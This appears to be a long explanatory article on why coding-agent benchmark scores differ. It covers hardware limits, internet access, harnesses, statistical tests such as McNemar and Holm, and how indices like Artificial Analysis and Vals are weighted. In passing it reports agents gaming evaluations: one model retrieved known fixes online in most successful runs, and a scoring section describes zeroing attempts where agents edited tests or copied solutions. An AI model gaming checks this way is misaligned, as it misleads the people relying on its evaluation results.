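A coding agent installs software, compiles programs and runs tests, so its score also depends on the computer it is using. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same Claude model and harness at six levels of machine resources. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-point difference in score between the strictest resource limits and no limits.

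The strictest setup treated the benchmark's recommended memory for each task as a hard limit and killed any run that exceeded it, even briefly. Infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of runs under this setup, compared with 2.1% at three times the recommended resources and 0.5% with no limit. The score barely changed up to three times the recommendation, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose by almost 4 points, more than twice the fall in the error rate, because the extra memory let agents solve tasks in ways that had not been possible before.

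One task, for example, involves fitting a statistical model. Some coding models start by installing a large collection of Python packages, which uses up all the memory on a small machine before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics themselves and need very little memory. The second group therefore has an advantage on a small machine that disappears on a large one.

The six-point gap is between extremes, and two careful testers would normally get closer scores. In the moderate range, Anthropic found a spread of just under 2 points. On 227 SWE-bench tasks, five times the memory added only 1.54 points. Anthropic's staff also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, probably because its servers respond more slowly when busy, but they did not measure this effect.

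Anthropic advises scepticism about any lead below 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their setups. That is a sensible rule of thumb for Terminal-Bench 2.0 but only a rough guide elsewhere. The Terminal-Bench team used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0, so mismatched setups should be less of a problem there.

### Internet access

Jain also tested models on SWE-Bench Pro with and without access to the internet and the project history. Without access, Opus 4.8 at max effort fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. Comparing the two Opus models with open access would exaggerate the newer model's progress by more than 13 points.

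An AI auditor judged that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful runs. The score fell by much less than that, which suggests that the model could have solved about three quarters of those tasks on its own. Cursor has an interest in the result because the article recommends private benchmarks such as CursorBench, but the article also reports that the score of Cursor's own model fell the most.

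Looking things up is a normal part of programming, so cutting off the internet also makes a test less realistic. According to Epoch AI, FrontierCode allows internet use but gives zero to runs in which the agent consulted a source containing the solution. This works only if the tester can reliably detect those runs.

### Attempts, missing tasks and new versions

Counting a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds raises the expected score, while averaging the attempts leaves it unchanged. The agent in the earlier example always solves 350 of 500 tasks and has an even chance of solving each of another 100, so its average score is 80%. If it gets three attempts at each task and needs only one success, it will solve an average of 87.5 of those 100 tasks, and its average score will rise to 87.5%.

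Testers sometimes leave tasks out because they cannot run them. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* mentions that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models. An agent that solved 334 of those 477 would score 70.0%. On all 500, it could score anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the 23 missing tasks it solved.

Even a minor update can change a benchmark substantially. According to Terminal-Bench (2026), version 2.1 changed 28 tasks, and several that no agent had solved before became solvable. Under the numbering rule the team later adopted, a change in the second digit means old runs only need regrading. Version 2.1 came before that rule and altered the tasks themselves, so its scores should not be compared with those from version 2.0.

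### One harness for all, or each company's own

Testers who use one harness for every model want to measure the models themselves. If the harness, budget and machine are the same, no model can score higher just because it had a better setup than its rivals. Other people can also repeat the test, especially if the harness is simple and open. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a benchmark that takes this approach, with every model running at maximum effort in the benchmark's own minimal harness.

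The main objection to testing every model under identical conditions is that those conditions may suit some models better than others. GPT-5.4 scored about 4 points lower with Terminus-2 than with Codex, and CAIS did not test whether Claude models would have scored higher with Claude Code. Some of Opus 4.6's 6.2-point lead in Terminus-2 may therefore be due only to its working better with a bare command line. Running every model at maximum effort has a similar problem, since some models do worse at that setting.

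Supporters of native harnesses, meaning each company's own, argue that customers buy a whole product. Someone who pays for Codex will never use GPT-5.4 in Terminus-2, so a Terminus-2 score does little to predict the performance they will get. Supporters also argue that native harnesses are fair because they let every model perform at its best.

A native harness makes it harder to know what caused a result. Some harnesses set or adjust the reasoning effort themselves, and Epoch AI notes that a tester may be unable to see or correct this. Harnesses also change often. During imec's tests, one release of Claude Code broke a feature that reuses earlier computation, and the share of text it could reuse fell from about 97% to 30%. Also, not all customers use the native harness. Many work in an editor such as Cursor, or want to switch between companies' models without changing tools.

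Which of the two approaches to use depends on the purpose of the comparison. A company choosing between Codex and Claude Code should compare them as products, each with its native harness. A company that has already settled on a harness should compare models in that harness. Anyone who claims that one model is better at programming than another should test both in at least two harnesses. The claim is fairly safe if the same model wins each time, but if the order changes, the better model depends on the harness.

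### What to demand beside a score

Anthropic gives a useful example of disclosure in a footnote to a Frontier-Bench chart in its Opus 5 announcement. It names the harness (mini-SWE-agent), the cloud system and the number of attempts (five, averaged). It also says that the older Opus 4.8 took over when safety filters blocked Opus 5. A few of the points credited to Opus 5 may therefore belong to Opus 4.8, which readers could not have known from the score alone.

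A score that someone intends to compare with another should come with these details:

- the exact model version, and any other model that could step in
- the harness and its version, including any changes made for the test
- the reasoning effort, and whether the tester chose it before or after seeing the results
- the limits on tokens, turns and time, and how the tester graded runs that reached them
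- the processors and memory for each task, and whether going over the limit ended the run
- what the agent could reach online, and whether it could read the project's later history
- the number of attempts, and whether the score is their average or counts any success
- the benchmark version, and any tasks or tests that the tester removed or changed
- who ran each model, and when

The last item matters because a launch table may combine scores from several testers. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) found that Anthropic scored Opus 5 at 26.9% on AutomationBench, a test of business tasks, while Meta scored it at 50.3%.

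Few announcements include everything on the list. When details are missing, the best substitute is a result from one tester who ran both models under the same rules. If no such result exists, a reader can compare the lead with the effects measured above. A 2-point lead is too small to trust when the machines may have differed, and even a 10-point lead on SWE-Bench Pro is doubtful if only one of the agents could go online.

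## Checking that a lead is larger than chance

When two agents are equally good, one will still usually solve a few more tasks than the other, even if the tasks are sound and the conditions identical. A table of percentages doesn't show whether the same agent would lead on a different set of tasks.

### The margin around a single score

Testers usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval around the score. If many testers each drew a fresh set of similar tasks, about 95% of their intervals would contain the score the agent would get on an unlimited supply of such tasks. The table shows how far the interval extends above and below the score when the agent gets one attempt per task.

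| Tasks | Margin at 50% solved | Margin at 80% solved |
|---|---|---|
| 66 | 12.1 points | 9.7 points |
| 132 | 8.5 points | 6.8 points |
| 500 | 4.4 points | 3.5 points |
| 1,865 | 2.3 points | 1.8 points |

An agent that solves 33 of 66 tasks scores 50%, but its long-run score could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 62%. Some coding benchmarks are about this small. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) gives margins of error of 9.1 points for DeepSWE, which has 113 tasks, and 13.6 points for SWE-EVO, which has 48.

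The simple formula is unreliable on small tests, especially when scores are near 0% or 100%. Opus 5 solved 50 of the 51 tasks in the Hard split of the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, and the formula gives an interval from 94.2% to an impossible 101.8%. The Wilson interval, which cannot go past 100%, runs from 89.7% to 99.7%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (2025) compared several methods on simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions. On the small tests, only Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained the true score as often as they should.

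### What extra attempts can fix

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes prediction noise, which is variation between attempts at the same task, from data noise, which is variation due to the choice of tasks in the benchmark. Averaging several attempts at each task reduces only the prediction noise.

Miller works out the benefit for a benchmark whose difficulty is spread evenly, from tasks the agent never solves to tasks it always solves. That formula gives these margins for the two smaller test sets:

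| Attempts per task | 66 tasks | 132 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.1 points | 8.5 points |
| 2 | 9.8 points | 7.0 points |
| 4 | 8.5 points | 6.0 points |
| Unlimited | 7.0 points | 4.9 points |

Attempting 66 tasks four times each takes 264 runs and gives the same margin of error as attempting 132 tasks once each. With only 66 tasks, no number of attempts would bring the margin below 7 points.

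Bjarnason and colleagues calculated from repeated runs on SWE-bench Verified that, with typical variation between runs, a tester needs nine runs of each agent for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement, and 36 runs for a 1-point improvement. But even 36 runs could establish only that one agent is better on the benchmark's 500 tasks, not that it would be better on another 500. Wang makes this objection to the confidence intervals in the original Terminal-Bench paper, which covered only prediction noise, the variation between runs on the same tasks.

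Some testers try to remove the randomness by setting a model's temperature, which controls how much its word choices vary, to zero. Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores still varied at zero, and that one of their models solved 20.4% of tasks at that setting, compared with 31.4% at its recommended setting.

### Comparing two agents task by task

Suppose that agents A and B each get one attempt at the same 132 tasks, with these results:

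| | B solves it | B fails it |
|---|---|---|
| A solves it | 50 | 20 |
| A fails it | 12 | 50 |

A solves 70 tasks (53.0%) and B solves 62 (47.0%), so A leads by 6 points. The agents had the same result on 100 tasks, so only the other 32 help to decide which is better.

If the agents were equally good, each of those 32 tasks would be as likely to go to A as to B. The chance of a split of 20 to 12 or wider, in either direction, would then be 21.5%. This probability is the p-value of the exact McNemar test. By the usual 5% standard, A's lead is not convincing. To meet that standard with 32 disagreements, A would have needed a split of at least 23 to 9, which is a lead of 10.6 points.

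Whether a lead is significant depends on how often the agents disagree, as well as on their scores. Suppose instead that they disagree less often, so that both solve 60 tasks, A alone solves 10 and B alone solves 2. The scores are still 53.0% and 47.0%, but a split of 10 to 2 or wider would arise by chance only 3.9% of the time, so the same 6-point lead is now significant.

Treating the scores as coming from two separate tests discards this information. In the first example, it would give A's lead a margin of error of 12.0 points, compared with 8.3 points for the paired calculation. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared the two methods on 40 pairings of small open-weight models. The paired method typically needed less than half as many questions to detect the same difference.

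Launch tables give percentages rather than results for each task, so readers usually can't run a paired test. On many benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, they can use the margin of error for one score instead, because Wang finds that it is about the same as the margin for a paired difference. With 500 tasks, one attempt at each and scores near 80%, a lead below about 3.5 points is doubtful.

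Pairing helps most when testers also average several attempts. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, Wang estimates that two models scoring around 50% must differ by 11 points for an ordinary unpaired comparison to detect the difference. Either pairing or averaging alone lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to 2–4 points.

If two models' confidence intervals don't overlap, the lead is probably real, but overlapping intervals don't show that a lead is due to chance. Cuadron and Gupta gave ten agents 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests, in which each request builds on the agent's earlier code. Opus 5.5 completed 66.7% of the chains (interval 61.3% to 71.9%), Opus 5 completed 61.6% (56.2% to 66.8%) and GPT-6 Astra completed 53.2% (46.7% to 59.5%). Opus 5.5 is clearly ahead of GPT-6 Astra, since their intervals don't overlap. Its interval does overlap with that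 of Opus 5, so that lead needs a paired test, which suits this case because both models attempted the same chains.

All these methods can exaggerate the evidence if tasks come in related groups. An agent that understands one codebase well may solve several of its tasks, so ten tasks from one project can provide less evidence than ten from different projects. Kotawala compared models with adjacent ranks in the top ten on a general-knowledge test with about 12,000 questions. The test could not reliably separate four of the nine pairs, or six after allowing for related questions in the same subject. SWE-bench Verified could have a similar problem because its 500 tasks come from only 12 projects.

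### The leaders on SWE-bench Verified

The SWE-bench team publishes which tasks each submission solved, so outsiders can run paired tests on its leaderboard. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran such tests on the 30 highest-scoring entries on SWE-bench Verified as of 30 July 2026. The two leaders each solved 396 of the 500 tasks (79.2%), and six more entries were within 14 tasks of them.

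The researchers applied the exact McNemar test to each entry and the one directly below it. None of the 29 pairs differed significantly, and the smallest p-value was 0.545. Neighbours were separated by a median of one task but disagreed on a median of 61. With 61 disagreements, an entry would need a lead of 17 tasks, or 3.4 points, for the difference to be significant.

The leaders mostly solve the same tasks. All of the top ten solved 285 tasks and none solved another 51, so only the remaining 164 could help to rank them. Removing tasks that every leading entry solves or fails spreads the scores out but doesn't help to separate the entries. When Liu and colleagues rescored the top 30 on the 209 tasks that some but not all of the top 20 solved, the spread of scores grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points. The test still separated none of the 29 pairs, because tasks that both agents solve or both fail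 don't affect its result.

McNemar's test can detect differences when they are large enough. On the full SWE-bench test set, which has 2,294 tasks, it found a significant difference in 14 of 23 pairs of neighbouring entries. The entries' scores ranged from 0.2% to 52.6%, and the median gap between neighbours was 42 tasks.

These results don't show that the leading agents are equally good. 500 tasks are too few to detect a real difference of a point or two, and agents that tie on repairing Python bugs may differ a lot on other work. Each entry is a single run of one model in one harness. The submissions date from 2023 to 2025, so the result doesn't apply to the newer models in 2026 launch tables.

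Faulty grading adds to the uncertainty. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) used results from stricter tests, which rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing patches. Before this correction, the leader and the entries statistically tied with it made up 23 of the top 30; afterwards, that group shrank to five. Better grading therefore separated the top entries from the rest more clearly, but the order from first to thirtieth was still unreliable because no neighbouring pair differed significantly.

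### Many comparisons at once

A 5% significance threshold wrongly finds a difference in, on average, one of every 20 comparisons between equally good agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so about two pairs would appear to differ even if all ten agents were equally good. Anyone who scans a leaderboard for convincing leads has to account for the number of comparisons, and a company that picks its best score from many hidden versions should do the same.

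The Bonferroni correction, which the hidden-version calculation also used, would require a p-value below 5% divided by 45, or about 0.11%. Holm's method is less strict and still keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/45, the next with 5%/44 and so on, and stops at the first one that is too large.

Among the top 30 entries on SWE-bench Verified, Liu and colleagues found significant differences in 194 of the 435 pairs without a correction, but in only 41 with Holm's method. If the agents were all equally good, chance would produce about 22 significant differences without a correction, so some entries really are better than others. The reliable differences are between entries far apart in the list.

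How strict the test should be depends on how many comparisons are being made. A buyer who decided in advance to compare A with B is making one comparison and needs no correction. Someone who picks the most striking pair after seeing all the results has in effect made every comparison and needs to correct for all of them. Kotawala recommends declaring the set of comparisons before looking at any p-values. When a leaderboard keeps adding results, each update is another chance for a false alarm. In Kotawala's general-knowledge example, a method that accounts for constant checking needed about 2.15 times as many questions.

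Leaderboards can avoid false precision by publishing tiers. Liu and colleagues start at the top and open a new tier whenever an entry is significantly worse than the current tier's leader. This divides the top 30 into three tiers of 8, 12 and 10 entries, or two tiers of 19 and 11 after Holm's correction. Neighbouring entries on either side of a tier boundary may still not differ significantly from each other. In the three-tier version, the last entry in the first tier solved 382 tasks and the first entry in the second solved 378, which is not a significant difference.

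*Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) gives each model a range of ranks. If two of ten models are significantly better than model M and three are significantly worse, M's rank is somewhere from third to seventh. A common shortcut is to resample the results many times and record how M's rank changes, but this works badly when models are tied. In simulations with ties, the ranges from resampling contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for ranges based on paired tests and Holm's method.

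*SWE-Duel* (2026), a head-to-head tournament for coding agents, uses resampling to estimate a range of ranks for each agent. GPT-5.5 in Codex came first with a range of 1 to 5, and Opus 4.8 in mini-SWE-agent came second with a range of 1 to 6. These ranges may be too narrow if several agents are really tied, but they are much more informative than the ranks alone.

### When a significant lead supports only a narrow claim

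A lead can be larger than chance and still be too narrow to call a model the best at coding. Oh's position paper on the phrase "state of the art" reports tests of leaderboard stability that showed how easily the order of leading models reverses. The phrase often appears in more than 30% of a major AI conference's abstracts. Oh argues that readers take it to mean a sizeable and consistent advantage, while a higher average shows only that a model ranks first on average.

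A statistically significant lead can still fail other tests. On the 57-subject knowledge benchmark, about 75% of comparisons among the top 20 models were significant, yet in 39% the model with the better average failed at least one of Oh's three tests. None of Oh's leaderboards covered coding agents, but an equivalent check on a coding benchmark would count the projects or programming languages in which the leader wins.

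One objection is that engineers just want the model with the best average. Oh accepts the average as a reasonable way to choose a model but not as proof of general superiority. Another objection, that benchmarks simply need more tasks, is correct about chance, since more tasks narrow the confidence interval. But more tasks of the same kind won't show whether the lead extends to other kinds of work.

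Many researchers already know this, and Oh thinks they keep making bold claims because such claims help get papers published. Oh asks conferences to have reviewers check whether the wording matches the results, and cites the reporting checklists that medical researchers adopted for clinical trials. Oh suggests phrases such as "ranks first on this benchmark", along with how often the model won and by how much, which would also suit a launch table.

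### How to report a tie

A good report of a tie includes enough information to repeat the calculation. For the first invented example, it could read: "A solved 70 of 132 tasks and B solved 62, with one attempt each. A solved 20 tasks that B missed, and B solved 12 that A missed. A's lead was 6.1 points, with a 95% interval from −2.3 to 14.4 (p = 0.22). The test did not show which agent is better."

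The results don't show that A and B performed equally well, because they are also compatible with a 14-point advantage for A. To claim that two agents are practically equal, a tester has to choose in advance the largest difference that wouldn't matter, then show that all plausible differences are smaller. The usual method requires the entire 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie within that limit.

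*TruthInsightBench* (2026) compares four coding agents on 40 scientific research tasks. Their average scores ranged from 58.4 to 60.3 out of 100, and no pair differed significantly. The researchers had defined two agents as practically equal if the 90% interval for the difference between their scores stayed within 4 points either way. All six pairs met this standard in a single run, and the widest interval ran from −0.06 to 3.79 points.

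The 90% interval for A's lead over B runs from about −0.9 to 13.1 points, so the trial has shown neither a difference nor equality. Showing that two agents that disagree this often are equal to within 4 points would take at least 940 tasks, according to the formula in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026).

Buyers can still choose between tied agents on other grounds, such as price or the quality of the working code. Among four statistically tied agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0, Dong and colleagues found that the median cost of a run ranged from $0.44 to $2.47. They also reran some of the tasks with Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which tied on the share they passed. On a task to speed up a financial calculation, all three passed every attempt, but Opus 5's median solution made the calculation 10.9 times as fast, while the other two models' solutions made it only 1.3 times as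 fast.

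## How independent indices are built and why they disagree

A flattering result is harder to get from an index that averages several benchmarks than from a single test, and the index's maker usually has no model of its own to promote. But the maker still decides which benchmarks to include, how to weight them, who grades the answers and when to replace a test. On 6 October 2026, Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* ranked Google's Gemini 4 Argon first, about two points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) published a new version of its Intelligence Index that ranked Opus 5.5 first, eight points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon.

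### Three coding benchmarks in one average

The Coding Agent Index from Artificial Analysis covers only programming. Version 2.1, from November 2026, gives three benchmarks equal weight. Two of them have "AA" in their names, which marks them as the company's own adaptations.

| Benchmark | Tasks | What the agent does | Score for one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | 132 | Changes an open-source project | 0%, or 70% to 100% |
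| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 66 | Works at the command line | Pass or fail |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA | 124 | Answers questions about a codebase | Pass or fail |

Each agent gets three attempts at every task. Artificial Analysis averages the attempts for each task, then the tasks in each benchmark, then the three benchmarks. Terminal-Bench has half as many tasks as FrontierCode but the same weight, so each of its tasks counts twice as much. An agent that solved one more Terminal-Bench task in all three attempts would gain about 0.5 points on the index.

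The small benchmark, Terminal-Bench, also adds the most noise. If task difficulty is spread evenly, as in Miller's example, and FrontierCode is treated as pass or fail, Terminal-Bench produces roughly half of the index's variance, and the index has a margin of error of about ±4.3 points. A lead of two or three points is therefore weak evidence that one agent is better than another.

SWE-Atlas-QnA's strict pass mark magnifies small differences between agents. Its 124 questions have 1,306 checklist items in total, between ten and eleven per question on average, and an answer passes only if it satisfies every item for its question. If an agent gets each item right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will pass a ten-item question 60% of the time. An agent that gets 97% of the items right will pass 74% of the time, so a two-point difference in item accuracy becomes a 14-point difference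 in the score.

### How FrontierCode grades a patch

FrontierCode is designed to measure whether a project's maintainers would accept a patch, which is a stricter standard than passing tests. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent-written patches that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Unlike human programmers, the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, so the result doesn't mean that half of the patches were useless.

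According to Lu and colleagues, more than 20 maintainers wrote the original FrontierCode tasks for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. The maintainer lists the checks for a patch and marks some as blocking, meaning that the patch would not be accepted if it failed them. A patch that fails any blocking check scores zero. In Artificial Analysis's version, a patch that passes all the blocking checks scores at least 70%, and the other checks determine the remaining 30 points. An agent with an overall score of 45% could therefore have passed all the blocking checks 45% of the time with perfect patches, or 64% of the time with patches that scored the minimum 70%.

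The checks go well beyond ordinary tests:

- The grader runs the agent's own new tests on the original, faulty code, where they have to fail. A test that passes there hasn't caught the bug.
- A scope check enforces the maintainer's limits on the size of the change.
- On complex tasks, a language model adapts the tests to the names the agent chose. This avoids the fault in the Pylint task from SWE-bench Verified.
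- A language model reads the patch and judges qualities such as readability.

In one task, the agent had to create a `LOG_WARNING()` function and use it for every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through the new function and printed the other lines directly. The program's output was correct, but if someone later changed where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its text, only the first line of that warning would go to the new place. The maintainer had made this a blocking check, so the patch scored zero.

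Whether a score of zero is fair depends on how people use the agent. Someone who reviews every patch would only have had to make a small correction to Opus 4.8's work, but if the agent had been working alone, the flaw would have gone into the project. FrontierCode better suits unsupervised use, and a model that writes working but untidy code will rank lower on it than on a benchmark that only runs tests.

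Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes tasks with 43% more blocking checks than before and more emphasis on what Cognition calls thoroughness. If a prompt reports a bug that also exists in neighbouring code, the agent should find and fix it in both places. FrontierCode's prompts leave more for the agent to work out than Terminal-Bench's do, which is another reason for the two benchmarks to rank models differently.

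Lu and colleagues claim that the original FrontierCode made 81% fewer grading errors than SWE-Bench Pro. On their page, they describe this figure in one place as covering only wrong patches that passed, and in another as also covering correct patches that failed. Cognition measured it on its own private tasks, so outsiders can't check which description is right.

### AI judges, refusals and cheating

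Language models do part of the grading in all three benchmarks. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, judges code quality in FrontierCode-AA and answers in SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA. In the latter, it votes five times on each checklist item. A program decides whether a Terminal-Bench attempt passes, and then Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 checks the record of every passing attempt for cheating. In FrontierCode-AA, a program scans for cheating and sends doubtful cases to Claude Opus 5.5.

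OpenAI and Anthropic models help grade agents from their own makers as well as from rivals. Artificial Analysis doesn't report a test for favouritism in its methodology. Taking five votes makes GPT-6 Luna's verdicts more consistent but would not remove a bias that affected all five. The opportunity for bias is smallest in Terminal-Bench, where the judge can only change a pass to a fail.

Artificial Analysis scores an attempt as zero if the agent edited the tests, copied the official solution or found the expected answer online. Agents may still install software and read documentation. In Terminal-Bench, an agent that searches for the solution, finds nothing and then solves the task itself still passes.

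Some tasks involve finding and exploiting security flaws, which models often refuse to do. If the model itself refuses and stops, the attempt scores zero. If the company's safety filter blocks the request, Artificial Analysis tries again up to ten times before giving a zero. A filter that blocks at random therefore barely lowers an agent's score on the index, even though it would annoy a customer. Sometimes the agent switches to another model that finishes the task, and the attempt is scored as usual. Artificial Analysis publishes refusal rates, and a blocked rate of 2% can have lowered an agent's score by at most two points.

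### Eight versions in seven months

| Version | Introduced in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May | Hard subset of SWE-Bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Atlas-QnA |
| 1.1 | June | DeepSWE replaces the SWE-Bench Pro subset |
| 1.2 | July | SWE-Atlas-QnA drops partial credit |
| 1.3 | July | SWE-Atlas-QnA's pass mark moves closer to Scale AI's own method |
| 1.4 | August | Terminal-Bench 2.1; attempts that cheat score zero |
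| 1.5 | September | Terminal-Bench 4.0 and DeepSWE 1.1; Claude Opus 4.5 judges SWE-Atlas-QnA |
| 2.0 | October | FrontierCode 1.1 replaces DeepSWE; GPT-6 Luna replaces Opus 4.5 as judge |
| 2.1 | November | FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench 4.1 |

Terminal-Bench appears in every version of the index, but in four different releases. SWE-Atlas-QnA is the only test that was never replaced or updated to a newer release, but Artificial Analysis changed how it graded that test four times. An agent's score in May is therefore barely comparable with its successor's score in November, even though the index kept the same name.

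Index makers select benchmarks, just as vendors do, and they too know how the leading models score on a test before they adopt it. But they apply each choice to every agent, including those it disadvantages, and they publish their version histories, whereas a vendor can drop a benchmark without telling anyone.

When Artificial Analysis (2026) updated its Intelligence Index in September, it said it had held back changes to keep the index stable through recent model launches. Waiting protects the company from the suspicion that it changed the rules in response to a particular model, but it also keeps nearly saturated tests in the index during the weeks when most people look at it.

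### How weights reverse an order

Suppose that two agents take three benchmarks:

| Agent | Writing patches | Command line | Answering questions | Equal weights | 60%, 20%, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 70 | 50 | 53.3 | 48.0 |
| Q | 50 | 55 | 45 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

With equal weights, P leads by 3.3 points. An index maker who thinks writing patches is the most important part of the job might give it 60% of the weight, which puts Q ahead by 2 points. If the other two benchmarks split the remaining weight equally, the order changes when patches reach half the total. The correct weight depends on the work someone wants done, so nobody can choose between a third and 60% from the scores alone.

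The ranking can also change while the weights stay the same. If the index maker replaces the command-line test with an easier one, on which P scores 95 and Q scores 93, P's lead on that benchmark shrinks from 15 points to two. With equal weights, Q now leads 62.7 to 61.7. A benchmark where all the scores are close has little effect on the ranking, whatever its stated weight.

### When the open-weight gap grew from 3 points to 12

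The Intelligence Index covers more than coding. Its version 5, published on 27 October 2026, combines nine tests in four areas. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives these weights:

| Area | Tests and weights | Weight of private tests |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% | 20% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% | 15% |
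| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt v2 (hard subset) 10% | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% | 15% |

Private test sets or unpublished answers now account for 60% of the index, which makes it harder for companies to train on the questions. For this index, Artificial Analysis runs models on FrontierCode in its own harness, Stirrup, whereas its Coding Agent Index ranks agent variants in different harnesses. The two indices can therefore produce different results for the same model on the same FrontierCode tasks.

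In version 4.3, the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader. In version 5, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, 12 points behind Opus 5.5 at 58, but Moonshot AI had not yet released Kimi's weights. The best models that anyone could download scored 32, which is 26 points behind the leader. The tests had changed between the two versions, so the wider gap is not evidence of a sudden collapse in open-weight AI.

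Version 5 may well measure the gap better, because tests near saturation hide differences between strong models. When Cognition ran the same eight models on both versions of FrontierCode, Opus 5.5's lead over the open-weight Kimi K3 was 10.4 points on the easier version and 27.8 on the harder one. Epoch AI also notes some evidence that makers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively for known benchmarks, which would have made the gap look too small in older comparisons.

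Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed furthest on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, which are both public, so private tests don't explain the largest differences. These two benchmarks have a quarter of the weight but account for nearly 7 of the 12 points that separate the model from Opus 5.5. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is also public. An index with more command-line work and less science would have shown a smaller gap.

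Some of the growth in the gap may also come from the change in scale. Artificial Analysis made the hard subset of CritPt, a physics test, by removing 30 of its 70 questions because seven leading models had solved them in every attempt. Suppose one model solves 50 of the 70 questions, another solves 40, and both solve all 30 of the removed questions. The gap is 14.3 points on the full test and 25 points on the hard subset, even though neither model's answers have changed. Twelve points on version 5 are therefore not four times as large as three points on version 4.3.

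Harder tests probably revealed a real difference that the old index had understated, but the size of that difference depends on the mix of tests. For example, the downloadable model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 is 4 points behind Claude Haiku 5.5 on the Intelligence Index but 2.6 points ahead of it on the Vals Index.

### Indices that answer different questions

Indices also disagree because their numbers do not mean the same thing.

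| Measure | What the number means | Do all models take the same tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Coding Agent Index | Average score on three coding benchmarks | Yes |
| Vals Index | Average score weighted by the size of US industries | Yes |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Position on an open-ended scale of general ability | No |
| METR time horizon | Length of task, in human working time, that an agent should complete half the time | Yes, but many models are missing |

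Vals AI's *Vals Index* weights finance at 52%, coding at 37%, law at 8% and tax at 3%, based on each field's share of the US economy. Vals AI uses the whole information sector as a stand-in for software work and calls the scheme a "vast oversimplification". The coding score averages Terminal-Bench 4.0 and two private tests, one on building whole applications and the other on moving projects to another programming language.

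In the late November results, Gemini 4 Argon leads GPT-6 Astra by 3.8 points on the full Vals Index, but GPT-6 Astra leads by 2.6 points on the index's three coding benchmarks. Someone choosing between the two for coding by overall score would pick the one with the lower coding score. The index version also matters. Vals AI released version 2.2 on 19 October, and by late November Opus 5.5 had moved from about two points behind Gemini 4 Argon to 1.3 points ahead.

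Vals AI has also shown that an index maker can shorten a benchmark with little effect on the ranking. To save money, it uses only 50 of the 120 command-line tasks in its code migration test. It searched for a set of 50 that reproduced the full results, and in the current version no model moved by more than two places. The chart's error bars show one standard error rather than a 95% interval, so two models may still be tied even if their bars don't quite touch. Vals AI notes that for benchmarks it runs only once, the bars also leave out variation between runs.

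Epoch AI builds its Epoch Capabilities Index with the method of Ho and colleagues, which can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. The index draws on 41 benchmarks, but a model needs results on only four. The scale has no maximum, and Epoch AI set it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. A model that is excellent at coding but weak elsewhere may get a low score, but Epoch AI publishes a separate scale for software engineering.

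Some of the older results in the Epoch index come from companies' own reports, so a company's choice of benchmarks can affect the index. Epoch AI acknowledges this and says it adds its own tests and independent leaderboards, whose results are published whether they are good or bad. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it for a model that few outsiders have tested.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses human working time as its unit. METR pays skilled programmers to do software tasks, records how long they take, and then has an agent try each task six times. It fits a curve of roughly this form:

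P(success) = σ( β (log₂ H − log₂ t) )

Here t is the time a person needs, σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Ho method, and β controls how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. H is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. With a horizon of two hours and β = 0.7, an agent should complete about 67% of one-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks. It should complete 80% of tasks that are about half an hour long. The horizon measures difficulty by how long a person needs, and an agent may finish a two-hour task in far less than two hours.

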